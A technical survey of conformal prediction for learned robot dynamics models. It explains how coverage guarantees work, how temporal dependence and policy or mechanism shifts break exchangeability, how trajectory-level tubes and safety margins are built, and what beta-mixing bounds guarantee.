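# Weighted and adaptive conformal inference for non-exchangeable dynamics data

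## Prediction sets for learned dynamics, and how exchangeability fails

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that places a set of possible outcomes around each of a model's predictions and guarantees how often, on average, the set contains the true outcome. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s. It is appealing because the guarantee holds for any model, however inaccurate, and for any data distribution and sample size. The only condition is that the data are exchangeable. Roughly, this means that shuffling the new case together with the data used to set the size of the prediction set would make no statistical difference.

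Data from robots, vehicles and other dynamical systems are rarely exchangeable. A robot's position depends on where it was a moment ago, and a new controller takes it to new places. Some of the proposed repairs bound the loss of coverage caused by dependence over time. Weighted methods give some of the old data more weight than the rest, and adaptive methods widen or shrink the prediction set as errors come in, which controls the fraction of misses over a long run. Judging any of these repairs requires knowing how the original guarantee works and which step fails without exchangeability.

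### From past errors to a prediction set

A world model, or dynamics model, is a learned model that predicts a system's next state from its current state and action. For a wheeled robot, the state could be position and velocity, and the action a motor command. A planner that uses such a model to steer a robot past a wall has to leave a margin, because the robot will not end up exactly where the model predicts. Traditional methods for choosing the margin assume that the disturbances take a particular form or that the model is correct. As Marques and Berenson note in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026), real robots often meet disturbances that are hard to specify, such as airflow near a wall or speed-dependent tire slip on ice.

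Split conformal prediction, which is widely used in robotics, sets the margin from the model's past errors. Here x is the current state and action together, y is the next state, and f̂(x) is the model's prediction of y. The user picks an acceptable miss rate α, say 0.1, and then does the following.

1. Train the model on one batch of data and freeze it. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that says how far an observed outcome lies from the prediction. The distance ‖y − f̂(x)‖ is the simplest choice.
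2. Take n further transitions that played no part in the training. These are the calibration set. Compute their scores S₁, …, Sₙ.
3. Compute k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and let q̂ be the k-th smallest score. If k is larger than n, set q̂ to infinity.
4. For a new state and action x, return the set C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂}.

With the distance as score, C(x) is a ball around the predicted state with the same radius q̂ everywhere. Dividing the distance by an estimate of the local noise makes the ball larger where the estimated noise is larger. The guarantee is the same for every score, but the choice of score affects the size of the sets. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) ranks this choice above every other decision in practice.

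If n = 19 and α = 0.1, then (19+1) × 0.9 = 18, so q̂ is the 18th smallest of the 19 errors, which is the second largest. If the two largest errors are 4 and 7 centimetres, the planner leaves a margin of 4 centimetres around each predicted position.

### Why the set contains the next state often enough

Random variables are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent. If the n calibration transitions and the test transition are exchangeable, then so are their n+1 scores S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁, because the model and the score were fixed beforehand.

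The test score Sₙ₊₁ is at most q̂ exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n+1 scores. A test score above q̂ has at least k calibration scores below it, so its rank is at least k+1, while a test score at or below q̂ has at most k−1 calibration scores strictly below it. Exchangeability makes every rank equally likely for the test score. With no ties, the test score is therefore among the k smallest with probability k/(n+1), and k was chosen so that this is at least 1−α. Ties can only raise the probability. In the example, it is 18/20, or 90%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof along these lines and adds an upper bound on coverage of 1−α+1/(n+1) when there are no ties.

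The coverage guarantee does not depend on the accuracy of the model or the shape of the noise. A poor model gets large sets but the same coverage. However, the score must be fixed before calibration. If an engineer calibrates two models and keeps the one with the smaller calibration error, the guarantee no longer holds, because the calibration data helped to choose the score.

Because q̂ can be infinite in step 3, the prediction set is finite only if k ≤ n, which rearranges to n+1 ≥ 1/α. Coverage of 90% therefore requires at least 9 calibration points, 99% requires 99, and 99.9% requires 999. A new error exceeds all n earlier ones with probability 1/(n+1), and without further assumptions there is no bound on how much larger it can be. If each calibration point requires a full run of a physical robot, the number of runs needed grows quickly at high levels of coverage.

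### Coverage on average, and coverage for the calibration set in hand

The 90% in the example is marginal coverage, the probability that the set contains the outcome, averaged over draws of both the calibration data and the test point. But an engineer usually calibrates once and then keeps the same q̂ for a long time. The engineer therefore cares about calibration-conditional coverage, the coverage probability given the calibration set actually drawn. This probability varies by chance from one calibration set to another, and a set that happens to contain only easy transitions gives a small q̂ and too many misses from then on.

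For independent draws without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of the true coverage as Beta(k, n+1−k). With 19 calibration points, this is Beta(18, 2). Its mean matches the 90% target, but its standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points. About 42% of calibration sets give a true coverage below 90%, and about 8% give less than 80%. With 1,000 points, the standard deviation falls below one percentage point.

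A slightly stricter level buys protection against an unlucky draw. The probability that calibration-conditional coverage falls short of 1−α by Δ or more is at most e^(−2nΔ²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for Δ gives the recipe in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012): run the same procedure at the level

α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Then, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration draw, the set covers at least 1−α of future outcomes. For α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the square root is about 0.039, so α′ is about 0.061 and q̂ moves from the 901st smallest score to the 940th. The formula is convenient but conservative, since using the Beta distribution directly gives the same assurance with roughly the 916th score. The formula also fails for small samples, because α′ is positive only if n exceeds ln(1/δ)/(2α²), which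 is about 150 here. The exact Beta calculation needs only 29 points.

Exchangeability is enough for marginal coverage, but this stronger guarantee, with its Beta distribution and correction, needs independent draws from a single distribution. With exchangeability alone, the quantiles of the calibration scores may not approach the true ones as n grows.

A stronger guarantee, 90% coverage at every individual state and action, is not possible without further assumptions. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that coverage can be guaranteed conditional on the calibration sample but not on the test input. As a compromise, Marques and Berenson split the inputs into regions and calibrate each region separately. The difference between average coverage and coverage at each input matters for robots. Suppose a car's prediction sets always contain the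 next state on dry asphalt but contain it only half the time on ice. If a fifth of all transitions happen on ice, average coverage is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, so the marginal guarantee holds, but only for that mixture of roads.

### Three ways in which dynamics data break the condition

Successive states of a moving system are correlated, and so are successive prediction errors. If the error drifts slowly, it mostly rises or mostly falls over a short window, so the newest of n+1 errors is the largest or smallest far more often than it would be if all ranks were equally likely. The coverage proof assumes equally likely ranks, so it fails.

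Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, isolate this effect in a simulation. They generate outcomes as Y = f(X) + ε, where each noise term ε is the sum of the latest t+1 values in a stream of independent Gaussian numbers, so noise terms close together in time are correlated. They give the conformal procedure the true function f, so the only defect is the dependence in the noise. At t = 0 the noise terms are independent and the 90% intervals cover 90%. For every larger t that they tried, coverage falls below 90% by an amount that looks proportional to t/n. The loss is therefore small for a long record with short memory, which is reassuring for many time series but much less so for a slow system with a brief calibration run.

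Exchangeability can fail when the policy, the rule by which the system picks its actions, changes. The collection policy that generated the calibration data can differ from the deployment policy under which someone uses the predictions. If the physics stays the same, so does the transition mechanism, the true conditional distribution of the next state given the current state and action, but the distribution of states and actions changes. For example, a more aggressive controller picks harder accelerations and therefore reaches higher speeds, which changes the distributions of both the action and the state in x. This is covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs that leaves the conditional distribution of outcomes the same. In the car example, a new route mostly over ice would be enough to lower coverage toward 50%.

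Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured the effect on data from a physical Franka robot arm. They froze a published world model that predicts image features of the next camera frame, and collected its errors on 192 one-step transitions from 15 episodes of picking, pushing and folding. (An episode is one run of the system from a fresh initial state to a fixed horizon.) The errors correlated strongly with how far the arm moved (0.80). Mittal and Gupta then sampled calibration transitions favoring small movements and test transitions favoring large ones. Under the strongest shift, with the model and robot unchanged, sets with a nominal coverage of 90% contained the outcome 55.0% of the time.

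The experimenters created the shift by resampling old transitions, without running a new controller on the arm. Because the resampling was random, correlation in time cannot explain the failure. The mechanism is also unchanged by construction, so the mix of movements is the only possible cause. The experiment does not measure how large a shift a real change of controller would produce. Tibshirani and colleagues found a milder version of the same failure outside robotics. In measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, tilting the distribution of the inputs lowered the coverage of 90% intervals to 82.2%.

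Sometimes the prediction set itself causes the change of policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the controller keeps a safety margin equal to q̂, which changes how the system moves, so the old calibration data no longer represent the errors that occur.

Exchangeability fails when the transition mechanism changes between calibration and deployment, so that the same state and action lead to a different distribution of next states. Marques and Berenson give the example of a car model tuned for ordinary driving but used on an icy road, where lower friction makes the next state more variable than the model estimates. If friction is not part of the recorded state, calibration errors from dry roads carry no information about errors on ice. Likelihood-ratio weights, which count each calibration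 point according to how much more likely its input is in deployment than in calibration, cannot correct for this because the inputs may have the same distribution as before.

Whether ice counts as a change of policy or a change of mechanism depends on what x contains. Marques and Berenson add a camera image of the ground, labelled by surface type, and they require that the calibration data include some driving on ice and that ice be equally slippery everywhere. Under those assumptions, a trip over ice changes only the inputs. Without the image, the same trip is a change of mechanism. The distinction matters in practice because a shift in states and actions can be seen in the inputs before any outcome arrives, while a changed mechanism shows up only in the prediction errors.

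### How much coverage a shift can cost

A common unit for such changes is the total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q it is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same outcomes. Its link to coverage is immediate. Suppose that the calibration transitions are independent draws from P and the test transition is an independent draw from Q. For any fixed calibration set, "the prediction set contains the next state" is an event, so moving from P to Q lowers its probability by at most TV(P, Q). Averaging over calibration sets gives

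coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q).

This holds whether the policy or the mechanism changes, provided that P and Q are joint distributions over state, action and next state. The robot-arm data show how pessimistic the bound can be. Mittal and Gupta report the total variation distance for each strength of shift, and subtracting it from 90% gives the minimum coverage that the bound guarantees.

| Total variation distance | Guaranteed floor | Measured coverage |
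|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| 24.6% | 65.4% | 81.6% |
| 46.4% | 43.6% | 69.0% |
| 63.7% | 26.3% | 55.0% |

The lower bound on coverage is far below the measured coverage in every shifted case, because it allows for the worst possible event, which rarely occurs. Only changes in the distribution of the scores can reduce coverage. If a robot moves to a differently painted room, its images may be entirely new while its errors stay the same size. The distance between the raw data distributions is then close to 1, but coverage does not drop. The distance between the score distributions gives a tighter bound, but estimating it requires outcomes from deployment, which are usually unavailable.

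When data are correlated in time, each transition taken alone may have the same distribution as every other, so we need to compare whole sequences. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound that covers this case. Coverage falls short of 1−α by at most the average, over all calibration points i, of the total variation distance between the original sequence and the sequence with the test point and point i swapped. For exchangeable data every distance is zero, so coverage is at least 1−α. The bound is nearly useless for a smoothly moving robot, because swapping the newest state with one from ten minutes ago creates two visible jumps. The swapped sequence is then easy to tell from the original, and the distance is close to 1. Yet in Barber and Pananjady's simulation, coverage losses are small when the record is long compared with the time over which the noise stays correlated. They explain this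 by comparing sequences with a stretch of time removed, so that the points on either side of a cut are nearly independent. Beta-mixing coefficients measure how this dependence fades as the time between points grows.

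## Calibrating on single steps or on whole trajectories

Treating a whole episode as a single data point avoids the problem of correlation between steps. If a robot runs the same policy many times, each time from a freshly drawn initial state, its episodes are exchangeable even though the steps within them are not. Reducing each episode to one number therefore gives exchangeable scores, including the score of the next episode, and the standard theorem applies unchanged. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) states the condition that the calibration runs and the future run must come from the same closed-loop process. In practice this means the same robot, controller and environment.

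The drawback is that episodes are scarce. A robot that logs 50 steps a second produces 1,000 steps in 20 seconds, but only one episode. Pooling the steps of all episodes and calibrating on them as if they were exchangeable can leave coverage well below the target. Suppose that ten episodes of 100 steps give 1,000 errors, and that the robot carries a different load in each episode, which fixes the size of its error throughout that episode. The 1,000 errors then contain no more information than ten. For 99% coverage, the threshold is the 991st smallest error, which belongs to the worst episode. A new episode is worse than all ten with probability 1/11, so the true coverage is about 91%.

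If the data come from one long run, there are no separate episodes to compare, and any guarantee needs an assumption about how quickly the dependence between time steps fades.

### Covering every step at once

A planner usually needs the entire path to stay inside the margin, and coverage at each step does not ensure this. If each of 50 steps has 90% coverage, all 50 sets contain the true state only 0.5% of the time when the misses are independent, and 90% of the time when the misses always occur together.

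By the union bound, the probability of at least one miss is no larger than the sum of the miss probabilities at each step, whatever the dependence between steps. To keep the probability of any miss over T steps at or below α, an engineer can calibrate each step separately at level α/T, using the error at that step from every episode. For α = 0.1 and T = 50, the per-step level is 0.002, and a finite prediction set requires n+1 ≥ 1/0.002, or at least 499 episodes.

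A different score avoids most of this cost. For each episode, take the largest error over the horizon:

S = max over t = 1, …, T of ‖y_t − ŷ_t‖,

where y_t is the true state at step t and ŷ_t the predicted one. Let q̂ be the k-th smallest of these n scores, as before. A new trajectory stays within q̂ of its prediction at every step exactly when its largest error is at most q̂, and this happens with probability at least 1−α. The balls of radius q̂ around the successive predictions form a trajectory tube. For α = 0.1 it needs only 9 episodes, however long the horizon, although with so few the radius is simply the largest error in any of them.

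The maximum score does better than the union bound because bad steps tend to cluster. An episode with five large errors counts as one bad episode under the maximum score, whereas the union bound adds up the five misses as if they had happened in five different episodes. However, the tube covers only the sampled times and gives no bound on the error between them.

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) compares calibrating on pooled step scores with calibrating on the maximum score from each episode. The agents follow spoken-style instructions through scanned buildings and choose among neighbouring viewpoints at each step, so each prediction set contains possible actions. Across 54 combinations of agent, dataset, score and target, average per-step coverage fell short of the target in 45 with pooled calibration and in none with episode calibration. For one agent and a 90% target, pooled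 calibration gave 85.4% coverage with 2.6 actions per set, and episode calibration gave 96.5% with 6.7.

Pooling is probably not the only reason for the shortfall. The calibration routes came from buildings that the agents had seen in training and the test routes from new ones, and the episode method also rescaled the score by the agent's confidence. Random splits of routes from the same pool give cleaner evidence because the episodes are exchangeable. With these splits, Feliren and colleagues found that coverage of whole routes stayed within 0.17 percentage points of the target on average. In new buildings, it fell below the target for five of the six agent-dataset pairs. Treating episodes as units handles dependence within an episode but not a shift between episodes.

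The same applies to a failure detector for a two-armed robot in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026). The detector smooths an anomaly score over time, keeps the maximum for each trajectory and sets its alarm threshold from normal runs alone. Hardware wear or sensor drift can still make its error rates wrong.

### What the maximum costs in width

Prediction errors usually grow with the horizon, because each step is predicted from earlier predictions and inherits their errors. The last steps then determine the maximum error, so the tube has the same large radius at the first step, where the prediction may be accurate to a centimetre. With a tube this wide, a planner may find no path through a gap that is safe.

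The remedy is to normalise the errors by time before taking the maximum. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, give each step a weight w_t and use the score

S = max over t of w_t‖y_t − ŷ_t‖.

The radius at step t is then q̂/w_t, so smaller weights late in the horizon give wider regions there than at the start. An optimiser picks the weights that minimise the (1−α)-quantile of S, subject to the weights summing to 1. It must use separate episodes, because the score has to be fixed before calibration. For simulated pedestrians, Cleaveland and colleagues used 50 of their 646 calibration trajectories to choose the weights.

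With a target of 95% coverage for the whole trajectory, the union bound covered 99.5% of pedestrian trajectories over 20 steps, and the weighted maximum covered 95.6%. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 over 25 steps, they covered 99.3% and 95.3%. The union bound's extra coverage comes from unnecessarily large regions. The weighted maximum shrank the regions more for the pedestrians than for the jet, which Cleaveland and colleagues attribute to the longer tail of the pedestrian errors. The union bound has to use a quantile far out in that tail.

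*Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (Pang and Margellos, 2025) subtracts an offset r_t from each error instead of multiplying it by a weight. The radius at step t becomes r_t + q̂, and an optimiser chooses offsets that minimise the average radius. Pang and Margellos compared the three approaches on four datasets. The table shows the total size of the regions for a 95% target, with the measured coverage of whole trajectories in brackets. The second column compares the number of calibration trajectories with the minimum the union bound needs.

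| Data and horizon | Available / needed | Union bound | Weights | Offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles, low noise, 25 steps | 500 / 499 | 4.12 (99.4%) | 1.05 (95.5%) | 0.88 (95.4%) |
| Particles, high noise, 25 steps | 500 / 499 | 8.41 (97.6%) | 6.41 (95.5%) | 5.60 (95.6%) |
| Drone, 10 steps | 200 / 199 | 14.95 (100%) | 11.91 (95.2%) | 11.22 (95.5%) |
| Covid-19 cases, 50 days | 160 / 999 | 165.4 (92.8%) | 220.4 (96.0%) | 186.2 (96.4%) |

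In the first three rows the calibration set has one more trajectory than the union bound needs for a finite radius, so the radius at every step is the largest error in the set. This makes the maximum scores look somewhat better by comparison, because with thousands of trajectories the union bound would use a less extreme quantile. In the Covid-19 row the union bound should return infinite regions. The reported regions are finite and have the same length for targets of 85%, 90% and 95%, presumably because the software used the largest observed error instead. They are the smallest regions in that row, but they miss the target coverage.

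Offsets gave regions about 14 to 17% smaller than weights did, on average over ten target levels. The optimisation also ran faster with offsets, in one case taking about a tenth of a second instead of more than two hours. With either method, covering a whole trajectory still means that one difficult step can set the score of an entire episode.

### From a tube to a safety claim

Suppose that a robot at position x_t must keep a distance of at least b from a pedestrian at y_t. If the pedestrian is within q̂ of the predicted position ŷ_t, the triangle inequality gives

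‖x_t − y_t‖ ≥ ‖x_t − ŷ_t‖ − q̂.

A planner that enforces ‖x_t − ŷ_t‖ ≥ b + q̂ at every step therefore keeps the required distance b from the real pedestrian whenever the tube contains the pedestrian's path, which happens with probability at least 1−α. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) describe this as tightening the constraint step by step in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. For other safety constraints, the extra margin is Lq̂, where L bounds how much the constraint function can change when y_t moves by one unit.

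The same argument works for a world model that predicts the robot's own path. If the predicted path stays at least b + q̂ from a wall and the tube contains the real path, the real path stays at least b from the wall. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. They calibrate a learned dynamics model with a weighted maximum score, then compute which states the robot could reach within the error bounds and check that all of them are safe.

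The theorem guarantees that the probability of an episode passing the check and then violating the constraint is at most α, but it does not limit the failure rate among the episodes that pass. With α = 0.1, if only a fifth of initial states pass, up to half of those episodes could fail without contradicting the theorem. The policy must also be the one that generated the calibration episodes.

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, avoid this last restriction by assuming that the robot's actions do not affect how pedestrians move. Their tube surrounds the pedestrians' predicted paths, and under this assumption the planner can choose any path without making the calibration data unrepresentative. The assumption is reasonable for a cautious car some distance away, but less so for a robot that cuts across someone's path.

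Their planner is a model predictive controller. At each step it predicts the pedestrians' paths, finds the plan that minimizes its objective under the tightened constraint, carries out the first action and then plans again. They use the union bound to prove two guarantees. The first covers an open-loop plan, which the robot makes at the start and never revises, so every prediction made at time zero must be accurate enough. The second covers the closed-loop controller and requires only the successive one-step-ahead predictions to be accurate enough. The second guarantee also assumes that the planner can find a feasible plan at every step.

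In the first test, three simulated pedestrians walked for 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds. Lindemann and colleagues used 2,000 trajectories to train a neural network predictor, 2,000 to calibrate it and 500 to test it. The target coverage was 95%, but the regions contained the whole path in 498 of the 500 test cases (99.6%), which again shows how conservative the union bound is. Replanning lowered the average cost of the robot's path from 414 to 367.1.

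The second test put a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. With 1,500 calibration trajectories, the car violated the distance constraint in one of 100 runs. This is encouraging, but the theorem does not fully apply. Each run had 60 planning steps, but there was only enough data to calibrate the regions for 30, so the same union bound guarantees 90% over the full run instead of 95%. The controller could also relax the tightened constraint when it found no feasible plan, and for each look-ahead time it used the smallest region found at any point in the run. One violation in 100 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

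### How quickly the episodes run out

Simulators can supply thousands of trajectories, but robot datasets are often much smaller than they look. The Robotic World Model is a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. A follow-up system adds an ensemble of five predictors and uses their disagreement to penalise a policy for going where the model is unreliable. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) re-tested both with the released code and data.

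The release has 10,000 rows, recorded at 50 steps a second. They come from ten 20-second episodes and contain only 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps. Since each episode supplies two of these, there are ten exchangeable units. That is just enough for a 90% tube, whose radius would be the largest of the ten maximum errors, but too few for a 95% tube, which needs 19. The release is about 0.13% of the data the original developers trained on, so the shortage is a problem for outsiders who want to check the model.

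Such a check matters here because the ensemble's own uncertainty is far too small. If the errors were Gaussian and the spread were calibrated, a band of one standard deviation around the prediction would contain 68% of the true values. Singh found that it contained 4.6% over the first 100 steps. This is coverage of each state variable at each step separately, which is much easier to achieve than coverage of a whole trajectory. The band is too narrow partly because the released code feeds the average prediction back to all five predictors at every step, so their disagreement does not build up as the error does. Letting each predictor continue from its own output raised coverage to 33%.

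To reach 68% coverage, Singh had to widen the band by a factor of 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps, so no single correction factor would work at every horizon. A separate factor for each horizon, fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth, brought the one-sigma band's coverage to within ten percentage points of the 68% target. The two-sigma band still covered only 84% at 100 steps, compared with 95% for a Gaussian, because large errors were more common than in a Gaussian distribution.

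Conformal calibration would avoid the Gaussian assumption by taking the 95% quantile directly from the data. The ensemble's disagreement could still serve as the local noise estimate in the score, since it ranks errors well (a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps). But a finite 95% tube would need at least nine more episodes than the release contains.

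## Temporal dependence: what beta-mixing guarantees

For a single long run, two theorems bound the loss of coverage in terms of beta-mixing coefficients, which measure how quickly the dependence between time steps fades. Both apply to unmodified split conformal prediction.

### How quickly dependence fades

Let Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁ be the transitions in order, with the test transition last, and let Z′ be an independent copy of the whole record, like a second run that has nothing in common with the first. The beta-mixing coefficient at gap τ is

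β(τ) = max over k of TV( (Z₁, …, Z_k, Z_{k+τ+1}, …, Zₙ₊₁), (Z₁, …, Z_k, Z′_{k+τ+1}, …, Z′ₙ₊₁) ).

Suppose we remove the τ transitions after step k from the record. β(τ) measures how much the distribution of what remains differs from that of a spliced record whose second part comes from the other run. If β(τ) = 0.01, no event's probability differs by more than one percentage point between the two, so the past and the future are almost independent across the gap. For independent data, β(0) is already zero. A process is beta-mixing if β(τ) tends to zero as τ grows.

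If a wheel switches between gripping and slipping with probability 0.3 at each step, its state mixes fast. For a two-state chain with switching probability p, β(τ) = ½|1 − 2p|^(τ+1). With p = 0.3, this is about 0.00005 at a gap of nine steps. With p = 0.001, it is still 0.07 at a gap of a thousand steps.

A random walk around a large ring mixes slowly. Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2024) note in *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* that, on a ring with v positions, the beta-mixing coefficient decays with the time gap τ at the rate e^(−τ/v²), so doubling the size of the ring quadruples the time the coefficient takes to fall to a given level.

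A periodic orbit never mixes. If a robot arm repeats a cycle of K distinct steps forever and recording starts at a random point in the cycle, one observed state determines all later ones, so β(τ) = 1 − 1/K for every gap τ.

### A bound from nearly independent blocks

Oliveira and colleagues assume that the data are beta-mixing and stationary, where stationary means that a stretch of the record has the same joint distribution whenever it starts. They cut the n calibration steps into blocks of length a and take every second block. The selected blocks are a steps apart, so replacing them with independent blocks changes the probability of any event by at most about β(a) per block. A standard inequality for averages of independent variables then shows that the fraction of scores in these blocks below a fixed threshold is probably close to its true value. The same argument works for the skipped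 blocks, so q̂ is unlikely to be much too small.

The blocks exist only in the proof, and the engineer never has to choose their length. Up to logarithmic factors, the loss of coverage for a score fixed in advance is of the order

min over τ of { √(τ/n) + 2β(τ) }.

A longer gap leaves less dependence but also fewer blocks. The square root comes from the method of proof, which requires the particular calibration set to be accurate, not only the average over calibration sets. The proof therefore allows for a coverage loss of about six percentage points at n = 1,000 even for independent data, where the true loss is zero. This stricter requirement also gives a second guarantee, which is useful to an engineer who calibrates once. With high probability, the fraction of steps covered over a later test window is close to the target.

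In simulations, the coverage losses were much smaller than this. Oliveira and colleagues generated series in which each value is λ times the previous value plus Gaussian noise. They trained models on 1,000 steps, calibrated on the next 500 and predicted one more step from the latest 11 values. Over 10,000 repetitions, coverage stayed above 89% for λ up to 0.99, against a target of 90%. An earlier version of the work, *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022), reports 81% at λ = 0.999 and 77% at λ = 0.9999. A disturbance in such a series takes about 1/(1−λ) steps to shrink by a factor of e, which is 100 steps at λ = 0.99 and 1,000 at λ = 0.999. Coverage therefore fell well below the target once this decay time exceeded the 500 calibration steps.

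Real series gave similar results. Oliveira and colleagues predicted minute-by-minute returns of the euro, Brent crude oil and the S&P 500 index throughout 2021, recalibrating each minute on the previous 500. Coverage over the year was above 89.5% for all three. Volatile periods were harder to cover. When they calibrated separately on the volatile minutes, coverage for crude oil was 87.1% with a 500-minute window and 89.3% with a 5,000-minute window.

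### Deleting a stretch and swapping the ends

Barber and Pananjady obtain a much smaller bound by comparing two rearrangements of the same record. They list the n+1 scores in order, with the test score last, and choose a gap τ and a position k.

- Sequence A leaves out the τ scores just before the last k, so it ends with the test score.
- Sequence B starts after position k+τ, runs to the end of the record and then continues with the first k scores, so it ends with S_k.

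With ten scores, τ = 5 and k = 3, sequence A is (S₁, S₂, S₈, S₉, S₁₀) and sequence B is (S₉, S₁₀, S₁, S₂, S₃). When at most k scores would remain after the deletion, both sequences are unbroken stretches of n+1−τ scores, one ending with the test score and the other with S_k. The switch coefficient Ψ_{k,τ} is the total variation distance between A and B, and Ψ̄_τ is its average over k from 1 to n+1.

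The proof then takes four steps.

1. The prediction set contains the outcome exactly when the test score is at most the (1−α)-quantile of all n+1 scores.
2. Deleting τ scores moves a quantile by at most τ ranks, so the full record can give way to sequence A at a small cost.
3. "The last score is at most the quantile" is an event, so its probability differs between A and B by at most Ψ_{k,τ}. The test score is therefore almost as likely to fall below the quantile as S_k is.
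4. Averaging over k replaces the test score with a randomly chosen score from the record. In any list of numbers, at least a fraction 1−α lies at or below the list's own (1−α)-quantile, whatever the dependence.

The result is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − min over τ of { τ/(n+1) + Ψ̄_τ }.

This inequality does not require stationarity. If the data are stationary, then Ψ_{k,τ} ≤ 2β(τ). This is because A and B each consist of two stretches separated by a gap of τ in the original record, so each is within β(τ) of the same pair of independent stretches. The deleted steps hide the join that made swapping single points easy to detect.

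Many world models use recent history as well as the current state, for example the last few camera frames. If a predictor uses the L previous transitions, the first L steps have no score, and neighbouring scores share inputs. For stationary data the bound becomes

coverage ≥ 1 − α − min over τ of { (τ+L)/(n−L+1) + 2β(τ) }.

A recurrent model whose hidden state builds up over the whole run has no finite L, so an engineer would have to compute each prediction from a fixed-length window to use this bound. Barber and Pananjady also prove that, without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most τ/(n−L+1) + Ψ̄_τ plus a rounding term, so weak dependence cannot make the sets very conservative either.

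The theorem explains their moving-average simulation, in which the loss of coverage looked proportional to t/n. Noise terms more than t steps apart are independent in that simulation, so the switch coefficient of the scores is zero at τ = t and the loss is at most t/(n+1). For t = 10 and n = 1,000, this guarantees 89.0% coverage, whereas the older bound allows a loss on the order of ten percentage points.

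No proof can improve the bound by more than a constant factor. For any b between 0 and 1, Barber and Pananjady construct a stationary process for which the minimum of τ/(n+1) + 2β(τ) is at most b, but coverage is at least (1−α)b/4 below the target. With probability b/4, this process follows a periodic orbit far longer than the record, and otherwise all its draws are independent. The score rises at every step along the orbit, so the newest score is almost always the largest and the prediction set misses the new point. In the worst case, the bound therefore overstates the loss of coverage by a factor of at most 4.4 at α = 0.1. But dependence in this process never fades, so the example does not show that a system with short memory loses as much coverage.

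### What the bound gives for a concrete system

Suppose β(τ) = 0.9^τ, α = 0.1 and L = 0. At n = 1,000, the best gap is τ = 51. Leaving out 51 steps lowers the guaranteed coverage by 51/1,001, or 5.1 percentage points, and the remaining dependence lowers it by 2 × 0.9^51, or 0.9 points. The guaranteed coverage is then 84.0%.

These figures assume that the score came from other data. If the first part of the run trained the model and the rest calibrates it, the first calibration steps resemble the training data more closely than the test step does, and their errors may be too small. The proof handles this by also discarding the first τ* calibration scores. With n₁ calibration steps, the guarantee is

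coverage ≥ 1 − α − min over τ, τ* of { (τ + ατ* + L)/(n₁ − τ* − L + 1) + 2β(τ) + 2β(τ*) }.

| Calibration steps | Score trained on other data | Score trained on the same run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.9% | 27.9% |
| 1,000 | 84.0% | 82.7% |
| 10,000 | 89.2% | 89.1% |

Training the score on the same run weakens the coverage guarantee only slightly once the record is long. For comparison, when the score is trained on other data, the full formula from Oliveira and colleagues, including constants and logarithms, guarantees coverage of less than 10% at n = 1,000 and about 64% at n = 10,000.

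At 50 steps a second, 10,000 steps take a little over three minutes. Logging twice as often would not help, because it would double both the number of steps and the number of steps over which dependence fades. The duration of the record relative to the system's memory is what counts.

An engineer can compensate for the loss by calibrating for higher coverage than required. At n = 1,000 the loss is 6.0 points, so calibrating for 96.1% guarantees 90%. This works only while the loss is smaller than the allowed miss rate. A 99.9% guarantee allows a miss rate of only 0.1%, and the loss is still 0.104 points at n = 100,000.

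The bound covers one step, but the same argument can cover a whole path if the score for each window of T steps is its largest error. Overlapping windows share data, and the last few windows before the test window are incomplete at the time of prediction. Together these effects add at most about 2T/n to the loss. For T = 50 and n = 10,000, a single run gives a 50-step tube with guaranteed coverage of about 88%.

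The guarantee is still marginal, and the fraction of steps covered in one deployment can vary much more than with independent data. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, simulated an extreme case, a Gaussian process whose correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. They calibrated on about a million steps and tested on the next million. With a 90% target, coverage of the test steps ranged from 84.3% to 94.0% across the middle 95% of runs.

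### Systems for which β(τ) is too pessimistic

Conformal prediction can still give good coverage for some systems that never mix. Suppose a robot carries an unknown load throughout a run. Early errors reveal the load, and the load affects all later errors, so β(τ) never falls to zero. But sequences A and B come from the same run, so they share the same load. If the motion mixes quickly for any fixed load, the switch coefficient is small, and calibration on the first part of a run is valid for the rest of it. The guarantee does not extend to a later run with a different load.

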